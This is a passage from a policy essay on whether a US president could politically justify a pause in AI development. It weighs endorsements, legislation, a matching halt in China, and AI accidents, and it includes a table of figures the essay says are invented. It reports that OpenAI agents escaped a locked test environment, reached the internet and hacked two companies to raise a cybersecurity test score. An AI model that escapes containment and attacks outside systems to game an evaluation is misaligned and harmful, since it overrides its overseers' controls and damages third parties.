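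The midterm elections improved the chances of some kind of AI law. A spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Trump could still veto a bill, and Cohen doubts that enough Republicans would break with him to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful, telling Stanton that Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction". Both were talking about regulation in general. A pause would be harder to enact, because most voters prefer safety standards to a ban.

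### Finding people to vouch for it

A pause would be easier to defend if people who understood AI and seemed likely to oppose a pause said it was necessary. The heads of the labs appear to meet both conditions, since they know their own models and a slowdown could cost them money. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But people who suspect regulatory capture will not see this support as a sacrifice, because they think the labs would profit from the rules. The labs could also withdraw their support as soon as a competitor got ahead.

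Military leaders would probably be more convincing. They want the best AI they can get, and few people would suspect them of trying to keep small software companies out of the market. The Joint Chiefs' support helped Kennedy in 1963 for similar reasons. They would also ask for something in return, most obviously permission to continue the Pentagon's own AI research during the pause. If a president agreed, that concession could defeat much of the purpose of the pause.

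### How much could these measures help?

As a rough guide, a pause in the earlier worked example helped the leader politically if the chance of a disaster was above about 10%. This assumes that the rival had an even chance of taking a visible lead and that the leader would lose 8 points of the vote if that happened. These numbers are invented, as are the changes below.

| What the president adds | Assumed effect | Chance of disaster needed before pausing pays |
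|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 10% |
| A trigger announced in advance | A lost race costs 5 points instead of 8 | 6% |
| A fixed end date | The rival has a 20% chance of a visible lead, but the pause prevents only half of the disasters | 8% |
| A matching halt in China | The rival has a 10% chance of a visible lead | 2% |
| A law passed by both parties | A lost race costs 4 points | 5% |
| Military and industry backing | A lost race costs 6 points | 7% |
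| A matching halt in China and a law passed by both parties | A 10% chance of a visible lead, which costs 4 points | 1% |

The end date helps less than one might expect, because a short pause gives China less time to get ahead but also prevents fewer disasters. A matching halt makes losing the race less likely and a law reduces the blame for losing it, so together they reduce the expected loss more than either does alone. An endorsement also reduces that blame, so having both a law and an endorsement may add little. China's agreement helps the most in this example, but it is the only item on the list that nobody in the United States can supply.

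### Accidents as political cover

A serious AI accident could make the danger as obvious to voters as a Chinese lead. OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in 2026, though none was serious enough to have that effect. On July 21 the company disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

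The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came out a week later, and Amodei said the incident was one of two things that had convinced him to call for a slowdown. He also saw why others might ignore it, since nobody was hurt, the financial damage was small and it looked like one company's mistake.

The Trump administration played down the danger. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). On September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed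 up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

These incidents gave politicians a reason to hold meetings and ask for promises, but they did little to help an American president defend ordering a pause. A hacked server produces no frightening pictures, and the known victims in July were technology companies that most voters have probably never heard of. A similar attack on a hospital or a public health insurer would probably alarm far more people.

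Amodei's proposal to make labs disclose serious incidents could help a president justify a pause, because a public list of near misses would be more persuasive than a forecast. But if the list grew long and the incidents caused little harm, people might conclude that AI accidents are a nuisance they can live with. An accident bad enough to settle the argument would give a president all the justification they needed, but the pause would come too late to prevent that accident.
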